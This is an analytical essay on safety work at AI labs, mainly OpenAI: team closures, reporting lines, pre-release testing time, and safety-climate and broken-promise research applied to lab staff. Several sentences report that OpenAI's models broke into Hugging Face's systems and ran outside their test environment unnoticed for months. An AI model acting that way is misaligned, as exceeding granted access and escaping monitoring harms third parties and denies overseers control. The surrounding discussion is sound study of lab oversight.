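According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety in 2023 and replaced that division with three teams: Superalignment; Safety Systems, for the release of current models; and Preparedness, for assessing the dangers of new ones. OpenAI now disputes reports that it has disbanded Preparedness.

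OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which closed in October 2024, worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced the closure along with his resignation. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that the team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist and the rest went to other teams, which Brundage did not name. Brundage said OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, and he thought he would be more persuasive outside the industry. His job had already narrowed as the company hired senior policy staff, which is common at fast-growing companies and need not have anything to do with safety.

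*Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* treats the closure as part of a decline and calls him one of the last of an old guard of safety and governance staff. Brundage's own statement was less hostile. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and he still encouraged people to work there. OpenAI offered him funding, compute credits and early access to models for his independent work, which it would have had little reason to do if it simply wanted to be rid of him. He worried that accepting the offer might compromise his independence.

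The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in early 2026 is weaker evidence. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, and that all seven of the team's employees moved to other teams. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing the team's work as ensuring that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds much more like safety work. But Ftrain quotes another version of the TechCrunch story, in which the team's job was to communicate the mission to the public and to employees. If that was its main job, closing it took few people, if any, off safety research.

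Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist, a new post for studying how AI would change the world. By August he had left OpenAI. Because he held the senior title for only about six months, his appointment is weak evidence that the company valued the function.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had also described separate leads for separate risks, so the two accounts differ mainly on whether a team still exists. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower job on self-improving AI after about five months in charge.

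These closures are much better documented than any at the other labs, possibly because reporters watch OpenAI more closely. xAI, with two or three safety staff, would barely have had a safety team to close.

### Demotion or integration

People who see these closures as demotion point out that a separate team has its own budget, its own deliverables and a leader who can speak for it. When the company breaks up the team, its members report to managers with other goals. If 20 people each spend half their time on safety after such a move, the company has lost the equivalent of ten safety staff, although it can truthfully say that nobody lost a job. The Next Web adds that no single team sees all of a model's risks now that the Preparedness work is divided by subject.

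There is also a reasonable case for placing safety researchers alongside engineers. A separate team may learn about a new model late and write its assessment after the engineers have made the important choices. The Next Web, which criticized the reorganization, acknowledged that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and ignored, and that many security organizations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for this reason. A safety researcher who works with the people training a model can also suggest a change while it is still easy to make.

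Researchers could test the two views by following the people for a year or so and counting how many still work mainly on the same problems. The evidence so far is mixed. Rosie Campbell left when OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, and Achiam left within months, but some former members of the Superalignment team continued similar work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI has not published where most of the others went or what they do now.

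Reporting lines are easier to check. In July 2026, Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The arrangement is a compromise because the specialists still answer to a head of safety, but disagreements between safety and research now go to one executive who is responsible for both. Whether that helps safety depends on how OpenAI judges Glaese's performance. If her pay and standing depend mainly on new models, she has a reason to favour research.

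The power to delay a launch is the most informative test, since a delay costs money no matter which department the objector works in. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, Campbell testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The board existed at the time, so having a separate safety body was not enough to stop a partner from releasing the model without its evaluation.

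In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the launch of its Astra model, citing the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. This was just after the reported closure of Preparedness, the team responsible for such decisions, which suggests that OpenAI could still restrain itself without that team. However, the company has not said who made the decision, and after the Hugging Face break-in even its commercial staff had good reason to be cautious. A delay at a calmer time, after a safety specialist inside a product team objected, would be much stronger evidence that integration works.

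OpenAI's board also has a safety panel, led by Kolter, that can halt a release. One of the company's sharpest critics is cautiously optimistic about the panel, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff", according to a profile of Kolter carried by SecurityWeek. Without staff of its own, the panel would depend on the company's researchers to tell it when something was wrong.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a review by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems passed specified danger thresholds. A safety specialist who could once have pointed to a written rule now has to persuade an executive, which is harder without a senior sponsor.

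Ordinary employees can see a team closure or a new reporting line on the day it happens, unlike a change to a compute budget. Schein lists giving out status among the ways leaders teach staff what matters, and a reorganization changes people's status publicly. The Financial Times found that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated OpenAI's staff. Staff may well draw stronger conclusions from a closed team than from a reduced budget, even when the closure barely affects safety research, as with Mission Alignment.

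### Access to unreleased models and plans

Much less is public about what safety staff can access. No large lab appears to have published rules on which safety staff may use an unfinished model or read the plan for the next training run, and most of the evidence is indirect.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's models had been active outside their test environment for months before anyone noticed. If so, the people responsible for safety lacked information about what the newest models were doing, and permission to open those models would not have supplied it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began testing in isolated environments and monitoring all tasks in which Astra acts on its own as an agent. These measures should give safety staff a fuller record, provided that they, and not only the security engineers, can read it.

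Access to plans matters because it gives a safety team time to prepare. Suppose a lab intends to start a four-month training run in January and release the model in June. A safety team that hears about it in January can prepare tests, ask for chips and examine early versions, while one that hears in May has to use whatever tests it already has. Both teams have access to the model before release, so an employer could describe their access in the same words.

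Putting safety and research under one executive might improve this, since Glaese presumably knows the training plans and can pass them on. That would be one of the clearer benefits of integration, and OpenAI could demonstrate it by saying how early its safety specialists joined the planning for each model.

### Time to test before release

A company can speed up only some of the work of testing a model before release. With enough chips, it can run thousands of fixed questions about biology or hacking through a model overnight. Finding out what an expert could do with the model takes longer, because somebody has to try an approach, study the result and then try another. Testers may also fine-tune the model (train it further on specialist material) to see how dangerous a determined user could make it.

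OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to sources whom Meyer cites. An OpenAI representative told The Washington Post, in remarks that techyes reproduces, that the company had compressed the safety review into one week and that this was "just not the best way to do it". A named spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners". Both statements could be true if the testers rushed but completed every planned test, in which case it matters who decided how many tests to plan.

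The representative also said OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had gone from allowing months for safety testing to allowing days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). A team of 20 testers, for example, would have 800 working days in eight weeks but only 100 in one week. Doing the same work in one week would require 160 testers, and even they could not run a test that depended on the results of a two-week test.

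OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Heidecke, who then led safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports. This is a reasonable answer for the fixed questions, which software can run in a fraction of the time, but it is less convincing for fine-tuning. OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model mentioned that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such results for newer models. OpenAI may have run those tests without publishing them. It said that it followed best practices and documented its methods. There was no common standard for fine-tuning tests that it could have broken.

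Another complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it then kept developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a version that nobody has fully tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing early does give a safety team more time, so the obvious remedy is to test a checkpoint thoroughly and then repeat the most important tests on the finished model. Repeating them adds days at the end, when pressure to launch is greatest.

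OpenAI does sometimes take longer to test a model. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) notes that this was the model's second delay. OpenAI would not be able to recall the model once people had downloaded it, so it had more reason than usual to be careful.

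The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to OpenAI, at least for its most dangerous models. OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown on 7 August and released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity and says that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing its testing while it improved security, so the 27 days were not all extra testing time. Constantin reports that about a month after the release, OpenAI shelved the launch of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed the company's own safety tests.

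David Robinson's complaint about the rush to launch appeared in the same week, though he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. His criticism is consistent with the cancelled launch, since a company can stop a model that fails its tests and still allow too little time to find less obvious problems in models that pass. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many days its testers had with either version of Astra.

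## Do employees judge safety priorities by what managers fund?

Staff at an AI lab see budgets refused, teams closed, tests rushed and, occasionally, a launch cancelled. People who think compute shares reveal leaders' values assume that staff can draw a sensible conclusion from such events taken together. Their critics worry that staff read too much into a shortage of chips. Both views depend on how employees form beliefs, which psychologists have studied for more than 40 years, mostly in factories. They study safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much priority safety really has at work.

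The findings suggest that employees judge managers largely by how those managers act when safety conflicts with output. Funding is part of that, but probably a smaller part than the argument about compute implies. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of funding separately from managers' other words and actions.

### Declared and enacted priorities

The psychologist Dov Zohar started this line of research in 1980 with a 40-question survey of workers at 20 industrial companies in Israel. Workers at the same company tended to agree about how much safety mattered there, and inspectors rated safety programmes as more effective at companies with higher scores. Workers' perceptions of management were one of the two strongest influences on a company's score.

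*A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan's Hospitals* lists the eight subjects that Zohar's survey covered, including safety training, the effect of the required work pace on safety, and whether safe conduct helps a worker win promotion. Two others, the status of the safety officer and of the safety committee, are similar to a safety team's standing at an AI lab.

Zohar and Luria (2005) explain in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* that employees look for patterns in policies, procedures and practices that often contradict one another. They discount what managers formally declare and pay attention to what managers do. For example, a worker who sees a foreman allow shortcuts whenever production falls behind learns that speed comes first. The worker could infer little from a single shortcut, because there could be many reasons for it.

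Conflicts between safety and output are informative because, as with Spence's signals, putting safety first then requires a sacrifice. In earlier research on army units, Zohar and Luria found that soldiers rated safety a higher priority when their officers more often chose it over the mission. The soldiers also agreed more with one another when the officers chose consistently across situations.

On this account, a safety researcher should learn little from one refused request for flex compute, but more from a year of refusals while other teams got theirs approved.

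Employees can believe managers mean well and still notice their inconsistency. Construction workers in *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, a 2020 study from Indonesia, said their project managers treated safety as a top priority and corrected problems quickly. They also said managers paid attention to safety inconsistently and showed no concern when people ignored procedures.

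### Top managers and direct supervisors

Employees form separate views of the company's leaders and their own supervisor. To study how these views are related, Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 factories. Over the next three months, observers visited each group at seven random times and recorded how safely people were working.

Workers behaved more safely in companies where they thought top managers put safety first, but their opinion of their direct supervisor fully explained this link. Zohar and Luria suggest that a supervisor's praise or criticism comes quickly and often, whereas a pay review comes once a year. Of the groups that rated their supervisor very differently from the company's leaders, 84 per cent rated the supervisor higher. Senior managers may tolerate a supervisor who is stricter about safety than they are, as long as it doesn't cost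 too much.

The Superalignment team looks like an extreme case of this pattern. Its members worked under Leike, who pressed for more safety research, while the executives above him refused to provide the chips. A survey that asked the team about "management" in general would have combined opposite opinions of Leike and the executives.

The factory study also checked whether workers' impressions were accurate. A senior safety inspector audited each plant for hazards that top managers control, such as noise, fire and toxic substances. The audit scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the workers' ratings of top management. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.) The workers' opinions therefore reflected real conditions at their plant, but only roughly. Because the study covered only 36 plants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere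 from about 0.15 to 0.7.

### What the questionnaires cover

Of the parts of safety climate, management commitment comes closest to being accepted by researchers as the core. It concerns whether managers put safety first when that means giving something up. *Measuring safety climate* (Flin, Mearns and colleagues, 2000) compared 18 questionnaires and found that 72 per cent dealt with management. The company's safety system and risk each appeared in 67 per cent, and work pressure and competence each appeared in about a third.

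Such a count shows which subjects researchers think are worth including, and they could all be making the same mistake. Cooper and Phillips (2004) argue in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that questionnaires may differ only because researchers write and label their questions differently. In their view, a theme is key only if it predicts a company's safety performance.

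Zohar and Luria focused on management commitment for a statistical reason. Workers' answers to their 27 questions about top managers fell into three clusters: enforcing rules, helping people learn, and informing them about safety. But workers who rated managers highly in one cluster usually did so in the others, with correlations above 0.8, so Zohar and Luria cut the list to 16 questions and combined the answers into one score for commitment.

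Three of the 16 questions are about money or equipment. Workers rate whether top managers supply all the equipment that safe work requires, whether they fix hazards quickly even at high cost, and whether they put a lot of time and money into safety training. A fourth is about whether safety staff have enough power to do their job. A companion set of 16 questions about the direct supervisor has only one on resources, also about equipment. Neither set covers the number of safety staff or safety's share of the budget.

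Most of the other questions are about managers' conduct, such as whether they stay strict about safety when work falls behind schedule and whether they consider it when setting production speeds and promoting people. An AI lab could use the question about production speeds almost unchanged by replacing "production speeds" with "launch dates".

A total score can hide a problem with funding. Suppose a worker gives top managers 4 out of 5 on thirteen questions but only 1 on the three about money and equipment. The average is 3.4, a little below the 3.7 the typical factory in the study scored. Someone who saw only the average would think the company was slightly worse than most, and would miss that the worker rated its managers well on everything except money and equipment.

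Zohar's theory depends on the difference between what managers declare and what they enact, but workers in this survey rated the two similarly, and the clusters were highly correlated. Managers who act on safety may also talk about it, or workers may form a general impression of their managers and answer every question accordingly. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Level and agreement

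Safety climate is a shared perception, so researchers have to check that people actually share it. They report the level of a climate, which is the average rating, and its strength, which is how closely people agree. The usual measure of agreement, r_wg, compares the spread of the answers with the spread that would result if people picked answers at random:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance of random answers)

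If every answer on a five-point scale is equally likely, the variance of random answers is (5² − 1) ÷ 12, or 2. A result of 1 means everyone gave the same rating. Researchers commonly require at least 0.70 before treating the average as a group's shared view.

Suppose five engineers at a lab rate the statement "management funds safety adequately" from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and they answer 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3. The mean is 2.4 and the sample variance is 0.3, so the agreement index r_wg is 1 − 0.3/2, or 0.85. The engineers agree closely that funding is poor. On another team, five engineers answer 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4. Their mean is also 2.4, but the variance is 1.3 and r_wg is 0.35. A manager who saw only the averages would think the two teams held the same opinion, but the second team has no shared opinion.

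At the 36 factories, the typical r_wg was 0.84 for ratings of top management and 0.80 for ratings of supervisors. Zohar and Luria nevertheless distrust the measure, partly because people rarely use the whole scale. If the five engineers on the first team would never choose 1 or 5, random answers would fall only on 2, 3 and 4, with a variance of 0.67. The same ratings would then give an r_wg of 0.55, which is below the usual threshold. To avoid this problem, Zohar and Luria used the standard deviation of the answers to measure agreement instead.

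A group can agree closely and still be wrong. Five engineers, for example, may agree about funding only because they all heard the same account from their team lead.

### Links to behaviour and to injuries

The most important test of a safety climate score is whether it predicts safe behaviour or injuries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled the results of 90 studies and treated safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards, separately from accidents and injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted them before it. The table gives their main results, corrected for measurement error. A "group" can be a team, a site or a whole company.

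| What researchers compared | Source | Evidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual's view of the climate and safe behaviour | Christian and colleagues | 31 samples, 15,327 people | 0.49 |
| A group's shared view and safe behaviour | Christian and colleagues | 10 samples, 598 groups | 0.51 |
| An individual's view and accidents or injuries | Christian and colleagues | 27 samples, 27,639 people | −0.14 |
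| A group's shared view and accidents or injuries | Christian and colleagues | 13 samples, 421 groups | −0.39 |
| A group's shared view and later injuries | Beus and colleagues | 11 samples, 448 groups | −0.24 |
| Earlier injuries and a group's shared view | Beus and colleagues | 10 samples, 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Earlier injuries and an individual's view | Beus and colleagues | 32 samples, 16,011 people | −0.16 |

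Safety climate is much more closely linked to behaviour than to injuries. Individuals' views of the climate share about 24 per cent of their variation with safe behaviour but only 2 per cent with injuries (these figures are squared correlations). Injuries are rare and depend partly on luck, since someone can skip the checks on a ladder for years without falling. The link to injuries is stronger for groups, perhaps because groups have more injuries to count and personal quirks tend to cancel out in a group average.

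The figures for behaviour are probably more useful to AI labs. Christian and colleagues found that an individual's view of the safety climate correlated at 0.59 with voluntary safety behaviour and 0.48 with compulsory safety behaviour, although the margins of error overlap. If the same is true in a lab, staff who conclude that safety is a low priority will probably still complete the required tests, but they may be less willing to do things that nobody requires, such as investigating a strange result in another team's model.

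Among individuals, management commitment had a correlation of 0.40 with safe behaviour, about the same as supervisor support, relations within the work group, and personnel practices. The best evidence that it matters more than other parts of safety climate comes from studies of injuries. Beus and colleagues found that a group's belief in management's commitment had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, based on 10 samples and 431 groups. Of the parts of safety climate they examined, only this one had a correlation that was both at least that strong and fairly consistent across several studies, though some variation remained unexplained.

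They also found that groups that rated their company's safety communication highly went on to have slightly more injuries, with a correlation of 0.19. This is weak evidence that talk does not help, because it comes from four samples with 96 groups in total and its margin of error includes zero. Ratings of managers' safety practices barely predicted injuries (−0.09). Groups that believed their managers were committed to safety did later have fewer injuries, but it is unclear what had persuaded them.

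More recent work has refined these findings. *How is safety climate formed* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) summarizes a 2018 meta-analysis by Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst that compared general questionnaires with ones written for a particular industry. The general questionnaires were more strongly linked to objective outcomes such as injuries, while the industry-specific ones were more strongly linked to people's own reports of their behaviour. A lab surveying its staff would therefore have some reason to include general questions as well as new ones about chips and model releases.

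### Which way the cause runs

A low safety climate score may be a result of injuries as well as a cause of them. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted a group's view of the climate (−0.29) slightly better than that view predicted future injuries (−0.24). The difference is too small to mean much, but employees do seem to revise their opinion of a company after someone gets hurt. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, a 2025 study from Tanzania, reports that workers' ratings of management's safety priorities "predicted" injuries in the past year, but those injuries happened before the ratings and could easily have caused the low scores.

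The same problem would affect a survey at OpenAI. If staff had rated the company's commitment to safety in August 2026, their answers would have reflected the Hugging Face break-in and the response to it, as well as years of budget decisions. Climate scores also go out of date. Beus and colleagues found that a score's link to later injuries weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The beliefs of OpenAI's staff in May 2024 are therefore weak evidence about the company today.

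Researchers often worry that a link is artificial when the same person rated the climate and reported the outcome. In the studies of individuals that Christian and colleagues pooled, 92 per cent of the outcome measures came from the workers themselves. But self-reporting doesn't seem to have created the links, because the links to injuries were no weaker when the injury figures came from medical or official records. For groups, the correlation was −0.42 with recorded injuries and −0.21 with self-reported ones, though the second figure came from only two samples.

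Workers' general feelings about their employer are harder to rule out. A meta-analysis by He and colleagues pooled 136 studies of what shapes safety climate and found a correlation of 0.58 between individuals' views of safety and their views of the organization as a whole, on matters such as communication and supportive leadership. This may be because good employers do well at both, but an engineer who is angry about something else may also rate safety funding poorly.

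Employees' safety ratings also depend on their personalities and on the kind of person a job attracts. He and colleagues cite evidence that people who are less emotionally stable notice more threats and rate the climate as less safe. Someone who joins a lab's safety team because they fear a catastrophe may need to see a lot of spending before they call it adequate, while a colleague in sales might be satisfied with much less. A difference between their ratings would not show which of them was right.

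Only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues pooled followed people over time in the field, so the correlations are poor evidence of cause. Experiments are better evidence, and Zohar and a colleague reported one in 2014. They collected reports from seven to nine workers per supervisor about each worker's latest conversation with that supervisor. They then gave one group of supervisors feedback on the messages they had conveyed, while a comparison group got none.

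Workers filled in questionnaires eight weeks before and after the 12-week programme. In the feedback group, safety climate, teamwork and independent safety audit scores changed significantly. Climate didn't change in the comparison group, but safety behaviour changed in both groups, so the feedback may not explain all of that change. Still, the trial is good evidence that what supervisors say in everyday conversations affects what their workers believe about safety.

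### Money apart from talk

The trial is some evidence against the view that employees judge safety mainly by what managers fund, because the supervisors changed the safety climate through conversation. It doesn't show that a chief executive could do the same with a speech. The direct supervisors were talking to their own workers about the job, and a supervisor who says "stop and fix that first" is setting priorities as well as sending a message.

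To isolate the effect of money, researchers would need to change a safety budget while keeping managers' conversations the same. They could randomly assign a company's sites to one of four groups: a larger safety budget, feedback for supervisors, both, or neither. If safety climate improved at the sites that got only money, and workers could see what the money had bought, funding would have an effect of its own. If it improved only where supervisors also changed how they talked, money would matter mainly by giving them something to talk about. No published trial of this kind seems to exist.

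The nearest substitute is to measure what managers do separately from what workers think, as Mearns, Whitaker and Flin did in *Safety climate, safety management practice and safety performance in offshore environments*. They surveyed workers on 13 oil and gas installations in two years, with 682 and 806 responses, and asked senior managers on eight installations each year about their safety practices. They compared both with accident records and found that some parts of safety climate were linked to the official accident figures. But safety practices include much more than spending, and eight installations would be too few to separate spending from the other practices.

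Even the broadest review, by He and colleagues, barely covers budgets. They found that the strongest influences on safety climate were the quality of people's relationships with their supervisors and colleagues, followed by the general climate of the organization and its leadership. Their "job resources" category covers things like autonomy and control over one's work, not funding.

If relationships matter that much, two labs could give their safety teams the same share of compute and end up with very different climates. An executive at one lab might explain why a request was refused, what got the chips instead and when the team can ask again, while the team at the other lab gets only a one-line refusal. Researchers at the second lab would probably think worse of its leaders, and an outsider couldn't tell why by comparing the two compute shares.

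### From factories to AI labs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from work with physical hazards, and several of its assumptions fit AI labs badly. A factory worker can see that a machine has no guard and would be the one injured by it. An AI researcher may worry about a system that doesn't exist yet and about harm to people outside the company. Accidents and near misses also give the factory worker frequent feedback, and lab staff mostly lack that feedback.

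Equipment also means something different in a factory than in an AI lab. A factory worker who complains that managers don't supply enough safety equipment is worried about protection. A safety researcher uses chips to do the job, so a complaint about too few of them may be no different from that of a capabilities researcher whose experiment is stuck in the queue. A fair survey would ask both groups of researchers about chips and compare their ratings.

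A survey of lab staff would also have to separate the danger of the technology from the priority the lab gives to safety. Beus and colleagues found that many safety climate questionnaires included questions about how risky the job was, although firefighting is dangerous however well a fire service is run. Answers to those questions were strongly linked to past injuries, which made safety climate look more closely related to injuries than it was. The confusion could be worse at an AI lab, where an engineer who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone could give every safety question a low rating, even if the lab's leaders had given the safety team all the compute it asked for.

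Safety climate surveys are common in other industries. In one survey of Dutch safety professionals, more than 60 per cent of organizations measured safety culture or staff perceptions of safety. No leading AI lab appears to have published such a survey, although some may have run one privately. Public evidence of what lab employees think comes mainly from resignation letters, anonymous interviews and petitions, which can't be used to calculate an average rating or measure how much employees agree.

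A lab could adapt most of Zohar and Luria's questions fairly easily. Staff could rate whether executives delay a launch when safety tests are unfinished, whether safety staff have the power they need, and whether promotions depend on safety work as well as on new models. They would rate executives and their own manager separately. The lab would also need to report managers' answers separately from everyone else's, since managers and supervisors in the Tanzanian steel study rated the safety climate higher than workers did.

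The factory survey's method is also worth copying. The researchers collected the anonymous forms themselves, during working hours, and made sure managers couldn't find out who had taken part. The response rate was 88 per cent. A lab with a similar response rate would hear from many employees who have never resigned, signed a letter or spoken to a reporter.

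## Does a broken promise do more damage than a small budget?

Zohar and Luria asked factory workers whether their managers supplied enough safety equipment, but not whether the managers had promised more. OpenAI's Superalignment team had grounds for both complaints, because it had few chips and far fewer than the company had announced. Most psychological research on broken promises links them to distrust and thoughts of leaving. However, studies that measured promises and deliveries separately found that people react mainly to what they get. If that holds at AI labs, OpenAI would have done nearly as much harm by giving the team 1 or 2 per cent of its compute without ever promising 20 per cent.

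### From an unkept promise to anger

A psychological contract is what an employee believes the employer has promised in return for their work. Denise Rousseau, an organizational psychologist, developed the idea in its modern form in 1989. Because the contract is a belief, two colleagues with identical job offers can have different psychological contracts, and their manager may not know about either. At OpenAI, for example, researchers who read the July 2023 announcement closely may have expected far less compute than those who only heard about it from colleagues.

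Morrison and Robinson (1997), in *When employees feel betrayed*, described how an unkept promise leads to anger. The employee has to notice a gap between the promise and what the employer delivered. The gap can come from incongruence (the two sides understood the promise differently) or from reneging (the employer can't or won't keep it). Vague or complicated promises make incongruence more likely.

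An employee who sees a gap also considers whether they have kept their own side of the bargain. In Morrison and Robinson's model, the employee perceives a breach when the employer's record is noticeably worse than the employee's own:

employer's delivery ÷ employer's promise < employee's contribution ÷ employee's promise

If a lab promised a team 20 per cent of its compute and delivered 2 per cent, the left side is 0.1. If the researchers did all the work they had agreed to do, the right side is 1. If they did only half of it, the right side is 0.5, and the lab still looks much worse.

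In this account, a breach is the employee's judgement that the employer fell short of a promise. Violation is the anger and sense of betrayal that may follow, depending on why the employee thinks it happened and whether the treatment seemed fair. Rousseau (2011) puts the average correlation between the two at 0.59, so they share about a third of their variation. Many people apparently notice a broken promise without getting very angry.

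*The development of psychological contract breach and violation* (Robinson and Morrison, 2000) tested the model on 147 managers, surveyed just before they started new jobs and again 18 months later. Managers were more likely to perceive a breach if the company was doing badly, if earlier employers had broken promises to them, or if they had many other job options when they joined. They felt more violated by a breach if they thought the employer had broken its word on purpose and had also treated them unfairly. Safety researchers usually have other job options, so they may be quicker than most employees to see a breach. How angry they get should depend more on what they think the executives intended.

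### Trust, commitment and leaving

*The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) pooled earlier research on eight possible consequences of breach and found a link with all of them except whether employees actually left. QIC-WD's *Psychological Contract Breach* (2020), a summary for managers of child welfare staff, describes the strength of each link in words. The table adds the range of correlations that psychologists usually mean by those words.

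| Outcome | Link with breach | Usual range of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust of management | Strong | 0.5 or more |
| Feelings of violation | Strong | 0.5 or more |
| Job satisfaction | Strong, negative | −0.5 or stronger |
| Commitment to the organization | Moderate, negative | −0.3 to −0.5 |
| Intention to leave | Moderate | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Performance of assigned work | Modest, negative | −0.1 to −0.3 |
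| Voluntary help beyond the job | Modest, negative | −0.1 to −0.3 |
| Actually leaving | None found | Close to 0 |

If the correlation between breach and intention to leave is 0.4 and scores follow a bell curve, about 63 per cent of the half of a workforce that perceives more breach would be keener to leave than the typical employee, compared with 37 per cent of the half that perceives less. For performance, with a correlation of −0.2, about 56 per cent of the first half would perform below the typical level, compared with 44 per cent of the second. A lab that broke a promise to its safety team should therefore expect trust to fall a lot and the team's work to suffer only a little.

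Zhao and colleagues also found that feelings accounted for much of the effect. Breach was associated with feelings of violation and mistrust, which were in turn associated with worse attitudes and weaker performance. An employee who noticed a broken promise but didn't mind would probably carry on much as before.

Nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had reportedly left by August 2024, which seems at odds with the lack of a link between broken promises and actual departures. But most people who want to leave a job need another one first, and the Superalignment team's members could get one easily. Anthropic hired Leike within weeks. *The impact of economic factors on the relationships between psychological contract breach* (Jayaweera, Bal and colleagues, 2021) pooled 134 studies to examine whether inflation and unemployment affect how closely breach is tied to performance and turnover.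 The same reasoning would apply to AI researchers, whose job market has strongly favoured employees. It is still unclear whether the broken compute promise caused the departures, because several of those who left gave other reasons.

These correlations are open to the same doubt as those from safety climate surveys, because people who already distrust the company tend to say it has broken its promises.

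Newer reviews have not settled the matter. In *Psychological Contract Breach and Outcomes*, Topa, Aranda-Carmena and De-Maria (2022) found eight usable reviews, seven of them meta-analyses, and called their own conclusions tentative because of flaws in the reviews and the underlying studies. Researchers often use "breach" and "violation" interchangeably, and they disagree about whether to measure breach by asking if the employer kept its promises, if it gave enough, or how what it gave compares with what it promised. Topa and colleagues also cite recent research in which breach had no link with engagement or assigned work, but people who perceived a breach helped their colleagues more and the organization less. A safety researcher might well react the same way, staying loyal to the team while giving up on the company.

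### Whether the promise itself matters

The usual measures have a more serious flaw for judging whether OpenAI's promise made things worse. Suppose ten teams each expect 20 per cent of their lab's compute because the lab promised it, but they receive 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 per cent. Even if morale depends only on how much compute a team receives, the team with the biggest shortfall will have the lowest morale, and the correlation between shortfall and morale will be a perfect −1. A researcher who measured only the shortfall would wrongly blame the broken promise. Separating the effect of the promise from the effect of the budget requires comparing teams that received the same amount after different promises.

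In *Breach and Fulfillment of the Psychological Contract* (2003), Lambert, Edwards and Cable asked workers separate questions about what their employer had promised and what it had provided in six areas, including pay, recognition and training. They then examined how each combination related to satisfaction. What workers received mattered more than what they had been promised. Workers were also more satisfied when an employer kept a generous promise than when it kept a small one.

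Montes and Zweig (2009), in *Do Promises Matter?*, went further by controlling what the employer promised. In two experiments, the first with undergraduates and the second with employees, several hundred people read about a hypothetical employer whose promises and deliveries were varied independently. Montes and Zweig then followed several hundred real employees over time, measuring promises and deliveries separately. Promises had a negligible effect on feelings of violation and on what people intended to do next. People even perceived breaches where the employer had promised nothing. McGuffin, in *Do promises matter to employees?*, a summary from the authors' university, gives training opportunities, benefits and pay as examples of such promises.

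If Montes and Zweig are right, employees who report a "breach" may often just be disappointed. When they get too little of something, they say the company has broken its promises, and they would say much the same even if it had promised nothing.

Two safety teams that each receive 2 per cent of their lab's compute illustrate the disagreement. The lab promised Team A 20 per cent and promised Team B nothing. The table compares them with better-supplied teams, assuming that each percentage point of compute adds one point to a team's morale and each point of shortfall from a promise subtracts a penalty. It shows the results with no penalty, a small one of 0.05 and a large one of 0.5.

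| Team | Promise | Delivery | Morale, no penalty | Morale, small penalty | Morale, large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 2 | 1.1 | −7 |
| B | None | 2% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D | None | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If a broken promise itself does the damage, Team A should be much worse off than Team B, as in the last column. If only what is delivered matters, the two teams should feel the same. Montes and Zweig's results are closest to the columns with no penalty or a small one.

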